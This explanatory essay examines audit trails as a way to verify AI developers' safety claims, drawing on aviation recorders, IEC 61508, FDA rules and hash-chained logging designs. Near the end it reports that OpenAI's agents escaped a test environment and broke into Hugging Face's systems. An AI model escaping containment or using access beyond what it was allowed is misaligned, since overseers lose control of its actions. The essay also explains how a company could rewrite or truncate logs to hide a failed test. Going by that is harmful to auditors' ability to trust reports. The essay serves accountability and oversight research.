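# Audit trails as a way to verify claims about AI development

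## What did the 2020 report propose?

An audit trail is a chronological record of the steps and decisions involved in designing, building, testing and running a system, detailed enough for someone to trace later what happened and who decided it. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long kept such records. In April 2020, 59 researchers from universities, AI companies and policy institutes argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) that AI needs them too. They listed audit trails among ten mechanisms outsiders could use to check what AI developers say about their systems.

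### Claims that outsiders cannot check

By the time the report appeared, more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles. The principles were not binding, and it was often unclear what a company would have to do differently to follow them. Outsiders could not easily judge whether it did, and some critics spoke of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues compare this with air travel. Passengers board a plane because of the laws, norms, technologies and institutions that surround flying, not because the manufacturer's advertising mentions safety. Brundage and colleagues concede in a footnote that these safeguards sometimes fail too.

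The group wanted developers to make verifiable claims. A verifiable claim is precise enough that it could turn out to be false, and evidence and arguments can bear on how likely it is to be true. This is a weaker standard than formal verification in computer science, which requires a mathematical proof. The group's sample claims vary a lot in how well they meet the definition. An inspector could plausibly check whether a company follows the data-usage rules it has specified, but would have little way to check a promise to act in line with society's interests. The group acknowledges that narrow properties are easier to verify, while the public mostly cares about broad ones.

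*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* gives several reasons for making developers' claims checkable. People whom AI systems may harm deserve to scrutinise what developers tell them. Customers and governments can demand more of developers once claims are checkable. A developer that can't tell whether its rivals are cutting corners also has some incentive to cut corners itself.

The ten mechanisms fall into three groups:

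- Institutional mechanisms work on people's incentives and make their behaviour more visible. They are third-party auditing, red-team exercises (in which a team attacks a system to find its flaws), bounties for people who report bias or safety problems, and the sharing of incidents.
- Software mechanisms concern particular AI systems and their properties. They are audit trails, interpretability research (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) and privacy-preserving machine learning.
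- Hardware mechanisms concern computing equipment. They are security features for AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding of computing power for academics, so that they can test companies' claims.

Audit trails sit a little awkwardly under software, since much of what a useful trail has to hold is decisions by people.

OpenAI, where Brundage then worked, announced that it would look to adopt several of the report's ten proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that outsiders can still see little of how leading developers build, evaluate and safeguard their systems, and often can't tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

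### The audit-trail proposal

The proposal takes up little more than a page. Brundage and colleagues begin by saying that AI systems lack traceable logs of the steps people took in defining the problem and in designing, developing and operating the system. Without such logs, it is hard to hold anyone to account for later claims about the system's properties and effects.

The report defines an audit trail as a traceable log of steps in a system's operation, "and potentially also in design and testing". Including design and testing matters because a log of a model's daily operation is nearly useless for checking how a company developed it. In the narrow sense, a log is a record of events that running software writes automatically, but the report describes a much wider trail. It could begin with an institution deciding what problem a system is for, continue through training and development,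 and extend to the analysis of an accident afterwards.

More recent work also interprets the term broadly. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record (later changes can be detected) that links technical facts, such as data versions and test results, to the people who granted approvals or waivers.

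The 2020 proposal is meant for three kinds of user: third-party auditors; government regulators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board when it investigates crashes of self-driving vehicles; and companies themselves, when they volunteer safety-relevant information and want people to believe it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that standards-setting bodies, among which they include governments as well as private organisations, work with companies and university researchers to draw up audit trail requirements for "safety-critical applications" of AI. This recommendation is fairly limited, since it doesn't ask each developer to invent its own audit trail and it leaves out most uses of AI. Elsewhere in the report, they give autonomous vehicles and medical AI as examples of safety-critical systems. It is less clear whether a general-purpose language model counts as one.

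The report also recommends that any such standard be free to read, both because standards bodies often charge for their documents and because a free standard would have the most impact. Another reason, which the report doesn't state, is that a journalist or small charity that can't afford the standard can't tell whether a company has met it.

The requirements would depend on the application, but according to the report they would probably include a base set of traceability links. Traceability is the ability to follow an item through recorded connections, for instance from a safety requirement to the design that meets it, to the test of that design, and to the test's result. The report's list, which uses the terms of conventional safety engineering, links the safety requirements of the whole system to those of the software, the software requirements to the architecture and design, the design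 to the tests of individual modules, and so on up to the plan for final validation.

Suppose an AI model is required to give no useful help to someone making a dangerous pathogen. The recorded links would run from that requirement to the training data the developer removed and the output filter it added, then to the tests of both measures and the resulting scores. An auditor could follow the links forward to find out whether anyone tested the requirement, or backward from an impressive score to the requirement behind it. The method fits AI models imperfectly, since nobody writes a module-by-module design for what a neural network learns.

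Whoever picks the required links has to trade off efficiency, completeness and resistance to tampering, among other considerations. The authors name these in half a sentence and move on, but the tensions are easy to see. Keeping every output of a popular model costs storage and piles up users' private conversations, while keeping less leaves gaps in which an awkward result can disappear. Entries that nobody can quietly alter make better evidence, but they also make it harder to fix an honest mistake or to delete personal data. (On tampering the authors point to Verifiable Data Audit, a proposed project for establishing confidence in logs of data use.)

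Developers can already produce records of code changes, logs of training runs and copies of everything a model outputs. But according to the 2020 report, AI had no equivalent of the flight data recorder on a commercial aircraft, or of the detailed standards in other fields, such as IEC 61508, a functional-safety standard that many industries require.

Records need an accompanying argument to show that a system is safe. Engineers in safety-critical industries make this argument in an assurance case, a structured document that links a top-level claim, such as that a nuclear power plant is safe, to the evidence for it. Under the widely used Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework, the engineer breaks the top-level claim into subclaims and explains why particular evidence supports each one. Anything the engineer asserts without justification counts as an assumption, which critics can challenge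 directly. In some industries, regulators grant a safety certificate only once the argument satisfies them. An audit trail supplies part of the evidence for such a case.

### Audits, model cards and version control

An audit trail is material for an audit, which is an assessment that people carry out. In the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues describe auditing as a structured process of assessing whether an organisation's present or past behaviour is consistent with principles, regulations or norms. Brundage and colleagues add in 2026 that a qualified party does this to provide assurance to others. A trail can exist without an audit, as when a company keeps excellent records that no outsider opens, and an auditor may have to work without a trail, using only slides and interviews.

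In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a different kind of document, the model card, which is a one- to two-page record that developers publish with each machine-learning model they release. It has fields for the developer, date, version, intended uses and evaluation results, broken down by demographic group where that is relevant. The card serves prospective users well, but it is compiled for a particular release, and Mitchell and colleagues expressly do not require developers to reveal proprietary training techniques in it. Ojewale and colleagues call documents of this type "curated and static". The card reports the final score but has no field for how many times the developer ran the test or who decided that the score was good enough.

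Version control comes closer to an audit trail. Software teams use tools such as GitHub to record each change to a file, with its author and date, and Brundage and colleagues mention these tools as a way to show the history of individual documents. Machine-learning teams also use experiment trackers, which store the data, settings and scores of each training run. Ojewale and colleagues object that developers built such tools for their own needs, so the tools often don't record who approved a change, under what conditions and why.

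Ojewale and colleagues give the example of an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version was answering customers that day and with which settings. They also need to know who approved the deployment, and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix and on whose authority. In many organisations, Ojewale and colleagues write, these answers are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They propose recording decisions as separate entries in the audit trail, each stating who approved, waived or attested to something, when, why and within what limits.

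### An example claim

Imagine that an AI company publishes this sentence about a new model:

> The version we released is the version that passed our biological-risk tests, and the tests were finished before release was approved.

Biological-risk tests measure whether a model could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. People have already disputed a similar claim, even though it may look too basic to check. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report of April 2025, described a dispute over safety tests that OpenAI ran on "checkpoints", intermediate versions of models still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may be true, but an outsider with only the company's word can't tell how large the differences were.

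To check the example claim, an outsider would need at least the following:

- An identifier for the exact model that users received, along with its surrounding configuration, such as standing instructions, filters and access to tools. Brundage and colleagues in 2026 warn that seemingly modest changes to the configuration can materially alter what a system does, even when the model underneath stays the same.
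- An identifier for the exact model and configuration that the testers examined, and a log of every change made between testing and release.
- The test plan and the pass mark, with the date on which someone fixed them. A pass mark chosen after the scores came in is worth very little.
- The full results, including failed runs and repeated ones.
- The start and finish times of each test.
- The decision record for the release: who approved it, at what time, with which results in front of them, on what conditions, and whether anyone waived a test.
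- The deployment record, with the time at which the model first went live and where.

Auditors could do some of this today. Brundage and colleagues describe a "moderate" level of audit that lasts months. Auditors compare statistical signatures of the model they tested with those of the model in use, and read release checklists and decision records. They still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

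An assurance case would break the company's sentence into subclaims about identity (same version), outcome (it passed) and order (tests first, approval second). These subclaims leave out the assumption that the tests are adequate, and all of them could be true of a model that passed a weak test. A trail would let an outsider see which test the company used, but judging the test takes expertise in biology.

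### What the proposal leaves open

The proposal does not specify which fields an audit trail should contain or what file format it should use. This is partly deliberate, since Brundage and colleagues leave the details to standards bodies and want companies to have some flexibility in the documents they present. As a result, two companies could both truthfully say they keep an audit trail while keeping records that an auditor could not compare.

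The 2020 report does not settle who may read an audit trail. It names the users but doesn't state what each of them may see. Its chapter on auditing gives a partial answer, in which independent auditors receive privileged and secure access to material that a company has good reason to keep from the public, such as trade secrets and personal data. The public would then rely on the auditor's account of the trail rather than the trail itself.

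The 2020 report set no retention period for audit trails, although it proposed using them to analyse accidents, and an accident may happen years after the release decision that led to it.

The most serious gap is that Brundage and colleagues list completeness as a design consideration but describe no way to test for it. If the company in the example ran its biological-risk tests four times and recorded only the run that passed, every entry in the trail could be accurate and the trail would still mislead. They acknowledge a similar difficulty with incident sharing, where additional mechanisms would be needed to show that a company had shared everything. They also suggest that an auditor who finds more computing power than the audited project accounts for might uncover unreported activity. That could expose a hidden training run, but it would probably miss three hidden test runs, which use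 little computing power compared with training.

By 2026, Brundage and colleagues were calling this the "completeness problem". For the highest levels of assurance, they call for ways to detect withheld information, including protected channels for whistleblowers and random sampling of logs. In January 2026, they judged that audits at those levels were not yet feasible.

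## What do audit trails in aviation, industrial safety and medicine show?

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues cited the flight data recorder and IEC 61508 as examples of what AI lacked. The two cover different halves of an audit trail, since a flight recorder logs what a finished machine does and IEC 61508 concerns the records engineers leave while they build one. Flight recorders are the best place to start because lawmakers have had to decide in detail what they must record and who may use the recordings.

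### Flight recorders

US airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder picks up conversation, radio calls and background noise. Investigators can often use these sounds to work out engine speed or when an alarm sounded.

Regulators, not airlines, choose what the flight data recorder captures. *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, lists 91 parameters, and all jet airliners except some old models must record those required for their age. The oldest aircraft may need only 18. Those built after 19 August 2002 need 88, and newer Boeing 737s need three more for the rudder system. The regulation also sets how accurately and how often the recorder must sample each parameter. The recorder runs from the start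 of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll, so the crew can't select which parts of a flight to keep.

Both recorders usually sit in the tail, where they are most likely to survive. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, says in *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* that they can withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, a fire of 1,100°C for 30 minutes and the pressure 20,000 feet under water. *NTSB Seeks the Black Boxes*, a trade article from AviationPros, gives the fire test as an hour and describes testers firing a recorder from a cannon at an aluminium wall.

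The data recorder must hold at least the last 25 hours of operation. After a serious accident, the airline must remove it and keep the data for 60 days, or longer if investigators ask. Voice recorders have held much less. They held 30 minutes when they were introduced in the 1960s and later two hours, after which new sound overwrites old. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and descended to 100 feet, passing over two aircraft. The voice recording was overwritten before the airline's officials learned how serious the incident had been.

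The NTSB asked for 25-hour voice recorders the following year. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, issued its final rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), in February 2026. A 2024 Act of Congress already required them on airliners built after 16 May 2025. The FAA rule gives aircraft with fewer than 30 seats until February 2027 or February 2029, depending on weight, and the Act requires airlines to refit existing airliners by May 2030. Cost can't explain much of the delay for new aircraft, since the FAA estimates that a 25-hour unit costs at most about $5,200 extra.

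Privacy was the more serious objection. Of the 114 submissions the FAA received, 37 raised it. Pilots' unions feared leaks and disciplinary action, and some commenters thought that crews would speak less freely in the cockpit, which could itself cause mishaps. The law already restricts how people use the recordings:

- A committee, usually drawn from the NTSB, the FAA, the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union, listens to the audio and writes a transcript. Congress forbids the NTSB to release the audio itself.
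- The FAA may not use a voice recording to fine a pilot or take action against a licence.
- Under the US Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts* (2020), people in a lawsuit generally can't obtain unreleased transcripts. The version on govinfo makes an exception where someone needs the recording for a fair trial, and the court must then limit its use.

These protections are limited because investigators eventually return the recorder to its owner, often the pilots' employer, and the FAA concedes that it has no authority over what the owner does with the contents. The same worries have held up cockpit cameras. In *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*, the NTSB complains that the FAA, citing privacy, security and cost, has not required them.

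### Following a requirement through IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep people safe, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant, and sorts their safety functions into four levels. A rarely needed function must work more than 90% of the time when it is needed to meet level 1, and more than 99.99% to meet level 4. The 2010 edition recommends tracing requirements through to tests at levels 1 and 2 and "highly" recommends it at levels 3 and 4, where teams must justify leaving it out.

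Take an invented chemical reactor. The links for one requirement might run like this:

- System requirement: if the pressure rises above 10 bar, the inlet valve closes within two seconds.
- Software requirement: the controller reads the pressure sensor ten times a second and orders the valve shut within half a second of the pressure passing the limit.
- Design: a monitoring module compares each reading with the stored limit and sends the command.
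- Module test: testers feed in readings just below and just above 10 bar and record the response, along with the software version.
- Validation: engineers raise the pressure in the completed system and time the valve. It closes in 1.7 seconds.

If the requirement isn't linked to a test, an assessor knows that nobody has shown that the system meets it, however many other tests the system passed. The assessor also asks about the purpose of any code that isn't linked to a requirement. Such code might be an override that holds the valve open, which a programmer added while debugging and forgot to remove.

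A subtler break occurs when engineers lower the limit to 9 bar after the tests. No document has been falsified, but the module test shows a pass against the old limit. Before accepting the result, the assessor would want to see an analysis of what the change affected and a new test. Who may act as assessor depends on the stakes. An independent person can be enough at level 1, while level 4 requires an independent organisation.

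Traceability does not help with a requirement that nobody wrote down. If engineers never considered that a sensor might freeze, even a complete set of links will not reveal the omission.

### Medicine, and a first attempt to borrow from it

US regulations explicitly require drug and device makers to keep audit trails. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1997, covers the electronic records that companies must keep under the agency's other rules. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails showing when an operator created, changed or deleted an entry. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let FDA inspectors read and copy it.

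Under the FDA's audit-trail requirement, if a laboratory technician changes a drug's recorded purity from 97% to 99%, an inspector can see both figures and the time of the change. The requirement doesn't expressly call for a reason, which Ojewale and colleagues consider essential for AI. In 2003, the FDA told companies that it would use discretion in enforcing the requirement, although the underlying record-keeping rules still applied.

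Drug inspectors use the term "testing into compliance" for repeating a test and reporting only the passing result. The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity prohibits this, and a laboratory must document a scientific justification for excluding a result. Laboratory instruments often log each run automatically, so an inspector can compare the runs with the results that the company reported.

The FDA long required medical device manufacturers to keep a design history file, which contained or pointed to the records showing that they developed the design according to an approved plan. Since February 2026 its rules have followed the international standard ISO 13485, which requires a "design and development file" instead. The FDA also dropped an exemption that had kept manufacturers' internal audit reports out of routine inspections.

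*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, adapts the design history file to AI. It proposes a procedure for auditing an AI system inside the company before release, with the documents from each stage collected in an "algorithmic design history file". The procedure also borrows checklists and traceability from aerospace. The paper draws a warning from finance, where auditors for years worked "around the computer", checking accounts by hand without examining the automated system that produced them. Scandals in the 1970s then pushed companies to build controls into the systems.

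Internal auditors can see training data and unreleased models that outsiders can't, but Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. A company could follow the whole procedure without showing the file to anyone, whereas in the FDA's version an inspector can ask for it.

### The missing record behind Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel about five feet high blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening for an exit that the airline doesn't need. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts that should have secured it were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

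Boeing had a procedure that should have prevented this. In September 2023, someone at its factory in Renton, Washington, opened the door plug so that a supplier's mechanics could replace five damaged rivets beside it. Boeing required a removal record for such work, listing the steps for restoring the plug and the inspections needed afterwards, but nobody created one. The next day, when none of the door specialists were on duty, someone closed the plug without its bolts. Interior panelling soon covered the places where the bolts were missing.

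Boeing's production software blocked the final signature on a job until workers had cleared every exception attached to it, but it could only act on exceptions that someone had entered. The inspector who gave the final signature told investigators that she had checked the sign-offs for the rivet repair but had not looked at the aircraft.

During the same repair, the supplier's staff recorded on 6 September that they had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had merely painted over them. (The supplier later said that its mechanic had confused the aircraft with another.) The inspectors knew where to look because of the false entry. With no record of the plug's removal, they had no reason to look at the plug.

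Investigators had to reconstruct the events from text messages, emails, badge logs and photographs. One photograph shows the closed plug with bolts missing from all three visible positions. Staff had received a reminder in an informal tracking tool that a removal would need a record first. Boeing had kept its factory video for only 30 days. Nobody who gave a statement or an interview said they knew who had opened the plug or who finally closed it.

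Missing removal records were a long-standing problem at Boeing. Boeing's instructions for these records were more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required one. Boeing revised the instructions 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and they came up in 16 regulatory compliance issues from 2018 onward. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions. Its inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton in the year to September 2023 but did not cite this procedure in any of them. The FAA typically kept enforcement records for only five years. The NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, and listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor.

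A search after the accident found 62 earlier documented cases of workers opening or removing such a plug, all with the correct paperwork. The search could not find undocumented cases, so this is weaker evidence of good practice than it seems.

The voice recording of the flight was missing too, because the recorder kept only the last two hours of audio and nobody pulled its circuit breaker in time. The surviving audio starts more than an hour after landing. The data recorder still held about 68 hours, including the accident flight, so investigators could time the loss of cabin pressure to the second. Without the audio, they couldn't establish whether anything besides noise had stopped the pilots and cabin crew from hearing each other. They list more than 20 investigations since 2018 hampered by overwritten audio.

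### What carries over to AI

The data recorder on flight 1282 worked because it did not depend on anyone's diligence that day. A regulator had prescribed its contents, the airline could not legally fly without it, the casing protected the data, and an independent agency read them. Boeing's removal record had some of these advantages in principle, since the procedure was mandatory and Boeing keeps production records for the life of the aircraft plus ten years. But a person had to start the record, and work continued when nobody did.

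A gap in the trail therefore needs to have a consequence, preferably an immediate one. Boeing and its supplier have since designed a plug whose surrounding wall panel won't fit unless workers have engaged new retaining devices. An AI company could similarly set its release software to block any model without a signed test record for that exact version.

Legal mandates, protected storage and independent readers should work fairly well for AI, since none depends on how the technology works. Part 11's ban on obscuring earlier entries would make as much sense for records of a model's safety scores as for records of a drug's purity. Confidentiality rules like those for cockpit audio could also help, because an AI audit trail may contain users' conversations and employees' frank doubts about a release.

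Retention is harder because harm from an AI system may come to light months later, much as the San Francisco near miss did after the recording was gone. After a plane crash, everyone knows at once to preserve the evidence. Frequent changes make the problem worse. An airliner's design stays fairly stable for years, but an AI company may alter a model, its instructions or its filters many times in that period. After each change, as when the reactor's limit was lowered to 9 bar, the company has to work out which of the old test results still count.

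The IEC 61508 method loses the most when applied to AI, because it needs requirements that a test can settle, such as "close the valve within two seconds." A requirement like "give no useful help to someone making a pathogen" has no agreed threshold, and users can phrase a request in endless ways, so a company has to choose some tests to stand in for it.

AI also has no agreed equivalent of aviation's list of 88 parameters. That list grew over decades, partly because accidents showed which data were missing. The extra rudder parameters for the Boeing 737 followed two fatal crashes in the 1990s. Investigators suspected the rudder but had too little data to determine quickly whether it was the cause.

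## How would such a record be built, and how could an outsider check it?

A January 2026 audit trail design by Ojewale and colleagues sets out what language model developers should record at each stage, from collecting training data to handling incidents, and how to store the entries so that later changes can be detected.

### What goes into an entry

The design has three layers, which Ojewale and colleagues call capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small programs attached to the developer's existing tools write an entry whenever training starts, a test finishes, a model goes live or someone changes its configuration. People write the other entries, called decision records, which include approvals, waivers and attestations. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A waiver allows a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation,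 someone states that something is true, such as that testing is complete. Each decision record identifies the models or data concerned and refers to supporting documents.

The store layer adds every entry to a single sequence. Each entry has the same twelve core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, two hashes and an optional digital signature. The shared identifiers matter most to an auditor, who can use them to find every recorded event for one model, in order. The use layer is the software for retrieving these entries, comparing versions and exporting evidence. The company can also log the exports to record who inspected what.

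A test's score and pass mark would go in the free-form details, so the shared fields alone don't make two companies' records comparable. Ojewale and colleagues suggest "profiles" with extra requirements for particular sectors. A profile for high-risk uses might require an approval entry before any deployment entry.

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source prototype in Python. It attaches to a widely used training tool with a few lines of code, and a separate command-line program prompts managers for the details of each decision. The prototype covers only part of the design and leaves confidentiality out. It shows that a developer could add an audit trail without rebuilding its systems, but they report no trial in a working company. They leave it to later field experiments to test whether keeping such a trail changes how anyone behaves.

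### Four entries in a chain

The prototype protects its entries with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing one digit of the data produces a completely different hash. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

The four entries below might appear in the trail of the company that says it finished its biological-risk tests before approving the release, and that it released the version that passed them. The example is invented, and the hashes are cut to four characters (the prototype's have 64).

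| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May, 09:12. Checkpoint M7 saved. | none | 4c1a |
| 2 | 9 May, 17:40. Biological-risk test of M7 finished. Dangerous help in 6% of answers; limit 5%. | 4c1a | b82e |
| 3 | 10 May, 11:05. Head of product approves release of M7. | b82e | 09d7 |
| 4 | 12 May, 08:00. M7 deployed to all users. | 09d7 | e35f |

An auditor reading these entries would find that the company tested and released the same version, and that the test came before the approval. But M7 failed the test, so the company's claim is false.

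Suppose an employee now changes 6% to 4%. When the auditor recomputes the hash of entry 2, the result no longer matches the b82e stored in entry 3. The mismatch shows that someone altered the record and roughly where. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a similar library and reports that it detected all 2,000 random alterations made to its chains by editing, deleting, reordering or inserting entries. Nakrani points out that this follows from how a hash chain works, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code is correct.

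### Rewriting the chain

The employee's mistake was to stop after one entry. Someone who controls the whole file can change the score, compute a new hash for entry 2, copy it into entry 3, and do the same for every later entry. The rewritten chain passes every check. At the speeds Nakrani measured, rewriting 100,000 entries would take about four seconds. Digital signatures would stop an intruder from doing this, but not the company, which holds the signing keys.

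Deleting the end of the chain is even easier. If the company removes entry 4, the other three still verify, and M7 appears to be a model that the company approved but never released. Replaying the chain doesn't reveal that the last entries are missing, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it rules out such truncation. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them, but not at the final event, which has no successor to reveal the change.

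External anchoring deals with both problems. On the day of release, the company deposits its latest hash, e35f, with an independent party. The hash reveals almost nothing about the entries, so the company doesn't have to trust that party with its secrets. If the company later rewrites the chain, the new version will end in a different hash, and if it deletes entry 4, no remaining entry will match e35f. Anchoring in one public place also makes it risky to keep two versions of the trail, one for the regulator and one for the auditor. Each version would be consistent on its own, and in tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only the anchored system could identify the original.

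Anchoring can also help show when a pass mark was set. If the company submits a hash of its test plan before the test begins, it can't later change the limit from 5% to 7% without detection.

The company can still rewrite anything it has added since it last lodged a hash, so it should lodge hashes often. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches and build a Merkle tree from each batch by combining the events' hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash is left. To prove that an event belongs to a batch of 100, the company needs to supply only about seven other hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the final hash of each batch on a blockchain. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, they estimate a cost of $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They concede that a public log or a timestamping service may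 be cheaper and simpler for parties who can agree in advance on whom to trust. An AI company and its regulator should usually be able to agree on that, which makes the blockchain hard to justify here.

The best-known public log of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which covers the digital certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. The organisations that issue certificates submit them to append-only logs. Anyone can check that a log contains a particular certificate and that no earlier entries have been changed or removed. A bank, for example, can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. Browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, so issuers gain little by leaving one out. An AI company doesn't have the same incentive to log a failed safety test, because it has no need to show the result to anyone.

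In 2017 DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, proposed Verifiable Data Audit, a similar system for hospital data. Each time DeepMind's software used a patient's data, it would add an entry to a ledger stating which data it had used and why, and the hospital could check the ledger. The 2020 report still described this as a proposed project, and by then DeepMind's health team had moved to Google.

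### Entries that never reach the trail

Nakrani states that *AuditWeave* assumes events are recorded honestly when they are captured. If a tester enters 4% when the true figure was 6%, or leaves the run out entirely, the chain still verifies. External anchoring can't help, because it only locks in what the company chose to record.

Some omissions are accidental. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system for recording what AI agents do. In ten test scenarios, the system captured every expected call to a model or external tool. But its record was only about 65% complete when measured against all the streams of evidence that each scenario was supposed to produce, because it could not yet capture some categories of event.

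A crash can also destroy an entry that the software has created but not yet saved to disk. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much preventing this slows the software. On one Apple computer, a prototype that replied without waiting for the disk handled 27,193 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it saved each record before replying, it handled about 242 a second, and the delay rose to 16 milliseconds. Adding more parallel workers didn't help, because the records had to go into a single sequence.

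Sixteen milliseconds is short compared with the time a language model takes to answer. The limit of 242 entries a second would be a problem for a popular chatbot, whose operator would need many recorders or have to accept losing a few entries in a crash. The limit hardly matters for development records, since a company that enters a few hundred tests and approvals a day has no good reason not to save each one properly.

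Deliberate omission is much harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues approach it through the four AI Assurance Levels they proposed in January 2026, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | Estimated cost | Feasible when? (January 2026 view) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | The model's answers and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
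| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, decision records, staff across the company | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Any model, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

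At level 1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value and, according to Brundage and colleagues, can't detect intentional concealment. At level 2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose a company that reported only its favourable results. In the Boeing case, investigators couldn't go back to September 2023 to look behind the panel, but an auditor can retest a saved copy of M7. If it gives dangerous help in 6% of answers, the failure missing from the record no longer matters much for judging the model, but it still matters for judging the company, because the new result doesn't show whether anyone knew about the problem before release.

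Levels 3 and 4 require auditors to be confident that they have seen everything relevant. This is very difficult because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, someone can switch off a safety feature with a simple change or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors would also have to keep watching, since a company could do either the day after they finished. The most conclusive evidence is also often what the company most needs to keep secret.

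Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies. How well each would work depends on what the company has hidden.

- **Sampling of logs.** Auditors pick records at random and check them. To find omissions, they have to pick from a source other than the audit trail, such as the computers' own lists of completed jobs. Suppose a company ran 300 test jobs and left three failures out of the trail. An auditor who looked up 30 of the jobs at random would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one omission, and checking 150 would raise that to about 88%. This assumes that the company hasn't also edited the job lists.
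- **Accounting for computing power.** Even when auditors can't account for all of a company's computing power, the unexplained part limits how large a hidden model could be. Hidden tests would probably still escape notice.
- **Proof of training.** The developer supplies evidence that a particular model came from the training run it described. This would make it harder to pass off one model as another, or to hide where a model came from. It wouldn't reveal how often the developer tested it.
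- **Whistleblower protection.** This seems the most promising remedy for hidden tests, because somebody ran them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying bounties to people who report material omissions.
- **Adverse inference.** When a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors sometimes do. But the auditor has to know what to ask for.

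Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest another approach for AI agents, which they have not yet built. Special hardware would certify that every action had to pass through an unmodified copy of the recording software. A developer could presumably run its safety tests the same way. An outsider would then not have to trust that the recorder had been left on. However, the hardware could be compromised, and a test run on another machine would still leave no entry.

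### Keeping secrets while being checked

A thorough trail contains trade secrets, users' conversations and details that would help someone steal a model. The test questions in the example also need protection, because a list of effective questions about pathogens is dangerous in itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds that access to technical information improves assurance but increases the security risk. Employing auditors in-house reduces that risk but makes them somewhat less independent.

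Companies can use this conflict to keep an inquiry narrow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what happened after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

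Goyal and colleagues also tested whether more data or computing power can make up for an auditor having less access. Extra data and computing power helped more than access to the model's internal workings when estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. But access was decisive for detecting a developer that had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The results suggest that extra queries are a poor substitute for access when the auditor suspects the developer of cheating, but they may not carry over to large models, because both experiments used small models that the researchers trained themselves.

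Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers as a partial way around the conflict. A company publishes a signed reference to an entry along with a few harmless fields, such as the model's version and the hash of a test report. The report stays private, but an auditor who later gets permission to read it can use the hash to check whether it is the same report. Beshane warns, however, that hashing does not hide information that has only a few possible values. If a field can only be "pass" or "fail", an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches, unless the company adds random data before hashing.

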